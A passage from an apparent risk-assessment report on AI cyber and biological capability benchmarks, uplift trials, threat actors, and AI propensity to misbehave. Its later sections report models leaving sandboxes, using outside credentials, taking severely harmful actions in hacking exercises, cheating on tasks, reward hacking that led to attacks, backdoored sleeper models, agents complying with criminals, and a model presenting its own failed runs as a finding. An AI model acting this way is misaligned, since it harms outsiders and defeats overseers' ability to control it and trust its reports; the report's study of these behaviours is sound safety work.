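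Shorter tests can help separate these explanations. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges and had an average success rate of 59% on longer attack scenarios. This gap suggests that the model has the skills but struggles to combine them. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, because Irregular counted a short challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, whereas the 59% is an average.

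Allowing repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's score. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. If one success is enough to do the damage and failures have little consequence, an assessor should give more weight to the 88% than to the 10%.

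Published scores differ in how many attempts they allow at each task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on about 15 cyber benchmarks, or standardised tests. Most of the scores are for single attempts, but one of Anthropic's tests allows 8 attempts at each task and some of OpenAI's allow 12 or 16. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts at every task would score about 97% if it had 16 attempts at each, so comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest a large improvement in ability.

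The 88% figure depends on the attempts being independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but 20 attempts at each task don't raise its score. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by checking the results for each task. Attackers also can't always retry. Someone who searches downloaded software for flaws can fail thousands of times unnoticed, while an intruder in a live network may set off an alarm on the first mistake.

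The same arithmetic shows that a run of failures proves little. A model with a 10% success rate will fail all of 20 attempts about one time in eight, and the chance of it failing every attempt falls below 5% only at 29 attempts. Long attempts are expensive, so the AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

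### The UK institute's network attacks

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberate way in, so the models had to find one that its designers had missed.

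| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
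| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts. The rise from Mythos Preview's three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, since two equally good models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, and this makes a real gain more likely.

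Luck is a poor explanation for the Zero Energy results. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs only about 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also completed every run except those cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though the institute notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped.

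The headline figure in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Some reports contrasted the five hours with the five months that the institute spent building the range. The five months aren't a human baseline, because the comparison is between passing a test and making one, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) observes.

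The institute acknowledged several limits to the test. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer possible ways in but less to search through.

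For the power supplier's event tree, the result is poor evidence about how often attackers get into the offices, because of the extra access, and about how often staff would catch them, because the test had no defenders. It is much better evidence about how often an intruder who is already inside gets further, and it is a reason to doubt the tree's figure of one in ten. Even there, an analyst should be careful, because Zero Energy imitates a research company and the supplier's substations run on different equipment. For its next version, the institute plans to test an attacker outside the network separately from one already inside it.

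The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' skill, since better tools or more time could only reveal more of it. But alert defenders at real companies could push the success rate well below the 100% the institute measured.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

"Cyber capability" also covers several skills, and a model can improve at one much more than another. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

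Mythos Preview's gain in exploiting known flaws was real. Epoch AI combined the cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

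The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to a programme in which companies searched their own software with the model, so the increase could reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

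Epoch AI's most telling case is curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools were already very good. But curl is only one project, and it may have had few flaws left to find. A fairer test would give an older and a newer model the same unchecked code and the same budget.

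Epoch AI did find that, when searching for flaws, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves the people who check its findings a lot of work. The gain in exploitation is more worrying for the power supplier because it shortens the time between somebody finding a flaw and somebody using it, leaving the supplier less time to install a fix.

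### When tests become too easy

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws because the existing ones were *saturated*, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly registered. The highest achievable score is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. The creators of ExploitGym, an exploitation benchmark, told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its tasks were achievable. If that maximum is 65%, a model that scores 60% has completed 92% of the achievable tasks.

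Saturation hides differences between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on older benchmarks because both scored near the top, but newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench revealed the gap. ExploitBench didn't stay useful for long either. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it by September. Zero Energy was saturated even sooner, because two models solved it every time on its first use. Success rates can't distinguish those two models, although time and cost still can.

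One remedy is to include tasks that nobody expects current models to solve. Irregular sorts the challenges in its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, into four levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Models still have plenty of room to improve on Elite challenges. But both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model. An assessor shouldn't assume that a model must master one level before it can solve any challenges at the next.

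Saturation is most harmful when a developer relies on a test to argue that its model is *not* dangerous. Anthropic had this problem in August 2026 with its tests of whether models could automate AI research. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company wrote that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" and that it was less confident in its assessment as a result. The report also covered an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Once models pass, the developer has to rely on evidence such as its staff's impressions, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

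### Test scores and useful work

A model can also do very well on benchmarks and still be unable to do a job. To measure this gap, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. In October the best models averaged 65%, which the researchers call a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised all of that work.

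A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index alone would not have revealed this shortfall.

One of the October failures shows what benchmarks can miss. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that need judgement. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, so scores overstate how well models do on open-ended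 tasks.

The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* similarly argues that a high score on a security benchmark doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. But an assessor shouldn't discount every dangerous-capability score by the same amount. A computer intrusion doesn't have to be elegant to succeed, and the attacker can usually tell at once whether it has. The gap between test scores and real-world ability is probably wider for harms that depend on long projects with unclear feedback. For example, a model that mistakes its own errors for discoveries would be little help in working out why a laboratory experiment failed.

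### Turning a score into a claim about risk

CSIS proposes a way to connect scores to harm, using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. The ladder is everything that helps the actor reach the gate, including money, skill, materials and access. A model adds rungs to the ladder. It may explain how to enrich uranium, for example, but it can't supply the centrifuges or the ore.

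CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should establish. Here they are as questions, with answers for the attack on the power supplier:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the harmful outcome, and at what threshold? | A power cut of more than three days, which could kill more than 50 people |
| Who is the actor, and what do they already have? | A criminal group that can choose a target and negotiate a ransom but lacks skilled hackers |
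| Which bottleneck does the model weaken? | The shortage of people who can move through a well-secured network |
| How much does it change speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required? | GPT-6.2 Astra got through one such network for about $168. Zero Energy gives no measure of concealment, because nobody was watching |
| Which human and physical obstacles remain? | Staff who monitor the control network, and engineers who can restore power |
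| Could the same capability help the defence? | Yes. The supplier could use a model to attack its own network first, and Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July break-in in hours instead of days |

The answers would depend on who uses the model. An intelligence agency already employs skilled hackers, so the model might save it time without making any new attack possible. A lone amateur might gain far more skill from the model but still not know how to turn access to a substation into a long power cut. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Zero Energy tested models working alone, so researchers need trials with human participants to make that comparison.

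## Assessing people who might use AI to cause harm

An assessor who knows what a model can do still has to work out who would use it to cause harm, what those people could do without it, and how much it would help them.

### Classifying the actors

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale for classifying people who might steal an AI company's models. Its five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) each describe an operation by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scale for the theft of research secrets.

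| Level | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no inside access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no inside access. Also covers insiders, who have access but far fewer resources | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
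| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The levels apply to operations, so the same actor can appear at more than one. An experienced hacker who attacks thousands of addresses at random is running an OC1 operation. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. Someone assessing the power supplier from the earlier examples would need to know how much a hostile state cares about it before placing that state on the scale.

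Actors at the bottom of the scale can still do damage. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought several methods feasible even for OC1 actors, such as using exposed passwords, because these methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Ratings at the top of the scale are less reliable, since RAND found that experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 actors could do. Price is also a poor guide to what states can do. A newly discovered flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one pays little to use it again.

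The scale measures capacity in people, time and money, and AI can replace some of each. An OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against the Zero Energy network. A hobbyist couldn't expect the same results, because the testers had disabled the model's safeguards and accidentally given it a foothold. But assessors can no longer infer from a small budget that an attacker lacks skill. The scale also has no column for laboratory experience or biological materials, so anyone assessing biological threats would have to add them.

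The scale also doesn't record what an actor wants, which affects how much harm a break-in does. A gang that wants a ransom has a reason to leave the supplier able to restore power, because otherwise the supplier wouldn't pay. A state at war has a reason to destroy the backups, so the event tree's assumption that a quarter of the supplier's outages would last more than three days would probably be much too low for an attack by a state. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

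### Evidence of intent

Assessors infer intent from past attacks, threat intelligence and what AI developers see their users attempt. Each source leaves out particular people.

A past attack is strong evidence that somebody wanted to carry it out, but investigators can only count the attacks they detect. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The record also omits people who wanted to cause harm but lacked the means, such as someone who hoped to make a biological weapon and gave up in the first week. AI might help these people, so a history of few attacks is less reassuring than it looks.

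Threat intelligence fills some of the gaps. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of threats up to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders can't check the classified part, and agencies tend to learn most about groups they already watch. Security companies mainly see attacks on their own customers, and they have a commercial interest in people worrying about attacks. It may also be getting harder for analysts to identify attackers, and therefore to work out their motives. Analysts have traditionally recognised hacking groups by their software, but hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

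AI developers can sometimes see users preparing to cause harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's apparent intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

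The users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The strongest marker of high risk was using the model to move between machines inside a victim's network. In the power supplier's event tree, AI doubled the attackers' chances at this step. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model this way, while 560 used it to develop malicious software.

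These figures describe the people Anthropic caught better than they describe attackers in general. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer is missing from the data. The scoring also adds intent, capability and impact, whereas Singer's formula multiplies its factors, so a user with no real chance of success can still score points for intent.

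Biological misuse is even harder to recognise. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, which treats a later threat report from Anthropic as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. But the biological cases in Anthropic's report involved researchers whose work had both beneficial and harmful uses, and Anthropic concedes that it is often difficult to tell the beneficial uses from the harmful ones.

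Suppose a million people ask a model advanced biology questions and ten of them want to build a weapon. A filter that flags nine of those ten and one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 1,009 people. Fewer than 1% of those flagged have harmful aims, and most of the rest are biologists, so the number of flagged users overstates the number with harmful aims. Investigators can narrow the list by reading the conversations.

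### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference that AI makes, so measuring it requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. A gang that succeeds with a model's help might have succeeded without it. Researchers get the cleanest comparison by assigning people to the two groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

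The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76, the control group, could use search engines, videos and online forums, but no AI. Much of the information that models provide is also online, so if the control group had worked without the internet, the measured benefit of AI would have included help that a search engine could have given.

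Participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. The researchers registered this outcome before the trial started, so they couldn't later pick whichever result looked best. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

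| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Nine successes are far too few to conclude that AI made no difference.

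The cell-culture result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone, and met it when they counted only people who attended regularly. The second analysis is weaker because people who drop out may differ between the groups, so excluding them loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers also tested several tasks separately, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking result by chance.

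Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that it helped at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. But the AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. The trial suggests that AI helped modestly, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

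### How small trials mislead

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Active Site planned for 90%, assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That would have taken about 75 people per group. The tasks were much harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

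If the true success rates are p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 5% to 10%, p̄ is 0.075 and the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.05², or about 435 people per group. A trial designed like Active Site's would need 870 people, nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited, each spending up to 156 hours in a laboratory.

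A small trial can also exaggerate an effect it detects. If 4 out of 77 people succeed without AI, at least 12 out of 77 would have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant on a standard test. So if AI actually doubles the success rate, this trial will either miss the effect or show that AI at least triples it. Journals and journalists prefer significant results, so an assessor is more likely to see the exaggerated one.

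Researchers can get more information from a small trial by recording how far each person progressed, as Active Site did. But partial progress may not lead to harm, since someone who completes nine of the ten steps needed to make a virus has still not made one.

Assessors can also use cheaper tasks, such as biology problems solved on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used such problems and found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had experts' scores.

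This study had only 57 participants. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and written problems, and the researchers alternated them between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of at random. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. Even so, an effect this large is hard to explain by these flaws alone.

The participants' different tasks help reconcile the two results. Zhang and colleagues asked for correct answers, while Active Site's participants had to make something work with their hands. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. An assessor should therefore pick the study whose task resembles the bottleneck in the threat model. For a group with good technicians but no biologist to plan the work, the computer-based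 result is more relevant.

### From novices to experts, and from old models to new ones

Neither study measured how much AI helps experts. Experts have less to learn from a model, but they might still gain more than novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. In the laboratory trial, models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

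Ratios are a poor way to compare how much AI helps novices and experts. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance doubles and the expert's rises by only half, but the expert's gain is larger, at 20 percentage points compared with five. A risk model has to combine these gains with how many novices and how many experts would try.

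Age is a bigger problem for the laboratory trial. Its models date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. A finding of uplift probably still applies to newer models, unless a developer has deliberately removed the skill, but a finding of no uplift could be out of date within months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants' habits will also change, since people are still learning how to get good answers from AI.

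The control group's result should stay useful for longer. About 7% of novices completed the core tasks without AI, and assessors can use that figure as a baseline for estimating what newer models add. The figure would probably be lower for someone working alone, because Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hacking provides much more field evidence than biology because attacks happen all the time. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used software meant for authorised security testing, which lets an AI agent search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them. According to CyberScoop, they combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the victims suffered anything from outages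 to full break-ins.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that AI tools provide "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already use, but contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the tools exploit weaknesses that human hackers already knew how to exploit, but work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. One attacker can therefore do much more in a week.

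A rise in successful attacks can come from more attempts or from a higher success rate. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 2% succeed, there are 20 break-ins. There would be 60 if they made 3,000 attempts at the same success rate, or if they made 1,000 attempts and 6% succeeded. If only the number of attempts rose, existing defences are working as well as before, but if the success rate rose, they are stopping a smaller share of attempts. An assessor needs to know how many attempts failed to tell the two apart, and a report of "a marked rise" in successful attacks doesn't include that.

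Better detection can also raise the number of recorded attempts. AI agents currently generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders may notice attempts that a careful human would have hidden. Even a falling success rate can mislead, because many unskilled new attackers would lower the rate while adding to the number of break-ins.

The NCSC's emphasis on speed, persistence and low cost suggests that much of the autumn rise came from attackers making more attempts. There are also signs that attackers need less skill. The security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. This attacker used little skill, but nobody knows whether they had more. A trial, however artificial, has the advantage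 of a control group, which field evidence lacks.

An assessor who sees Artex, the most prominent of these tools, in an attack also can't infer from it whether the attacker is at OC2 or OC4. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would give a wider range of state and non-state actors the ability to break into networks.

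Finding more flaws doesn't immediately lead to more attacks either. At the start of November, software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update as AI uncovered them, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The attacks the NCSC described three weeks later used old weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed.

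In December the NCSC published a separate warning about what the newest models can do, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The autumn attacks are weak evidence about those models. CrowdStrike's analyst said many of the groups it tracks get by with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If such groups obtained a model that could complete Zero Energy, attacks could become more frequent and more likely to succeed than they were in the autumn.

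## Judging whether an AI system would act harmfully

A criminal who uses an AI model intends the harm and gets some of the skill from the model. If a model causes harm that nobody asked for, an assessor has to work out what the model itself was trying to achieve, and it isn't obvious that a model tries to achieve anything.

### What intent can mean for an AI system

A model's statements are weaker evidence of intent than a person's because training shapes them directly and a small change in instructions can change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic investigated break-ins by its own models in September 2026, its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

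An assessor can make considerable progress without settling whether AI systems really have aims, by treating an aim as an outcome that a system keeps working towards when its circumstances change. Suppose an AI agent that keeps a power supplier's grid stable switches off an alarm. It may have a stable goal of its own, such as keeping control of the grid. It may misbehave only in certain contexts, such as after reading a document about plans to replace it. Or it may have pursued its assigned task too zealously and switched off the alarm for interrupting the work.

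These explanations predict different behaviour. An overzealous agent would probably leave the alarm alone once the alarm stopped interfering with its task, while an agent that seeks control would probably still tamper with it. Testers can look for overzealousness by setting tasks that are impossible to finish within the rules. Context-dependent misbehaviour is harder to find because testers have to find a context that triggers it. A stable harmful goal is hardest to rule out because a capable system with such a goal would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes a related distinction between "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment.

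Testers can measure a system's *propensity*, how often it behaves in a given way under given conditions. If a system misbehaves in 5% of tests, testers can't tell from that figure why it does, and the rate may be far higher or lower under other conditions.

### Whether only capability should count

Some analysts argue that a threat assessment should count only capability, because the intent of AI systems is too ambiguous to assess. They say a model's apparent aims depend on context, and that it could have harmful tendencies that survive safety training and stay hidden until the right conditions arise. In Singer's formula, this means setting intent to 1 for every system. Nobody then has to trust a model's good behaviour, but systems with the same capabilities would be rated equally threatening even if their intent differed. Applied to countries, this method would rate France as much of a threat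 to Britain as a hostile state with the same missiles.

Measuring systems' propensity to act harmfully can reveal differences between them that measuring capability alone would miss. Anthropic tested several of its models in two kinds of simulation. The first was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The second used ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment it runs in.

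| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models, yet it misbehaved much less than Mythos 5. An assessment based only on capability would have ranked Mythos 5.1 as the riskier of the two. The table also shows that a model's propensity to misbehave varies with the situation. Sonnet 5 behaved best in the hacking exercise, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Sonnet 5 to try to leave the sandbox.

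Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to holding capability fixed. Researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy more practice at tasks that reward appropriate restraint, such as accepting that a task is impossible. They then scored how far each model argued its way around rules and inconvenient evidence, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The copy with extra practice averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left some early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers the omission a mistake.

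Differences between companies' models can be large too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The models may also differ in capability, but capability scores would hardly have predicted the 23-fold gap between Astra and Hydrogen.

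The risk from an AI system depends on its capability as well as its propensity to cause harm. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do ten times as much damage each time has five times the expected harm.

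Counting only capability seems right for deciding how securely to contain a model, because containment has to hold even if the propensity figures are wrong. Capability alone is a poor basis for choosing between two models or noticing that a new version is worse.

### Scenarios and audits

The most direct way to measure a model's propensity to misbehave is to put it many times in an invented situation where it could gain something by misbehaving, and count how often it does. In November 2026 Anthropic reported such a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

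The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance could easily move each figure by a percentage point. The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance in a test of that size. But these figures come from a different test from those in the table, so Mythos 5.1's 0% and Mythos 5.2's 3.1% don't show a deterioration.

An *alignment audit* automates the search for bad behaviour. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) describes two tools for this. In Petri, an auditor model invents scenarios, talks to the tested model over many turns, and simulates the tools it tries to use. Bloom tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour in more depth. Other models usually grade the transcripts (full records of a model's run), because there are too many for people to read.

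The result depends heavily on how the auditor behaves. Song and Qi trained their auditor on examples of manipulative behaviour and had it play a criminal who rephrased requests after each refusal. All eight leading models they tested eventually complied. The agents often did more than they were asked, for example by building systems for finding victims or laundering money. An auditor that gave up after the first refusal would have missed all of this. But few real users are so persistent, so these results are better evidence of what a determined criminal could get from an agent than of how it usually behaves.

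Audits can also miss a problem because nobody thought to test the situation that would reveal it. In June 2026, before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic's audit rated its alignment roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the later hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic had never tested for this with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

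The later exercise also has weaknesses. The auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably too high, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use. In addition, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning. The situations were in fact fake, so a model might be more careful with real people, or it might wrongly treat them as fake too.

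Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, so they can check whether a test detects behaviour they know is there. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training, so the fact that a model has had such training is weak evidence that it has no hidden tendencies.

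More recently, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to engage in *reward hacking*, in which a model collects the reward for a task in training without doing the task as intended. When placed in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. Learning to cheat on tasks had apparently made the variant more willing to attack outsiders. This shows that such training can have this effect, but an assessor still has to find out whether a developer's actual training has had it. A flaw that researchers plant may also be easier to detect than one that develops by accident.

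### Four incidents at Anthropic

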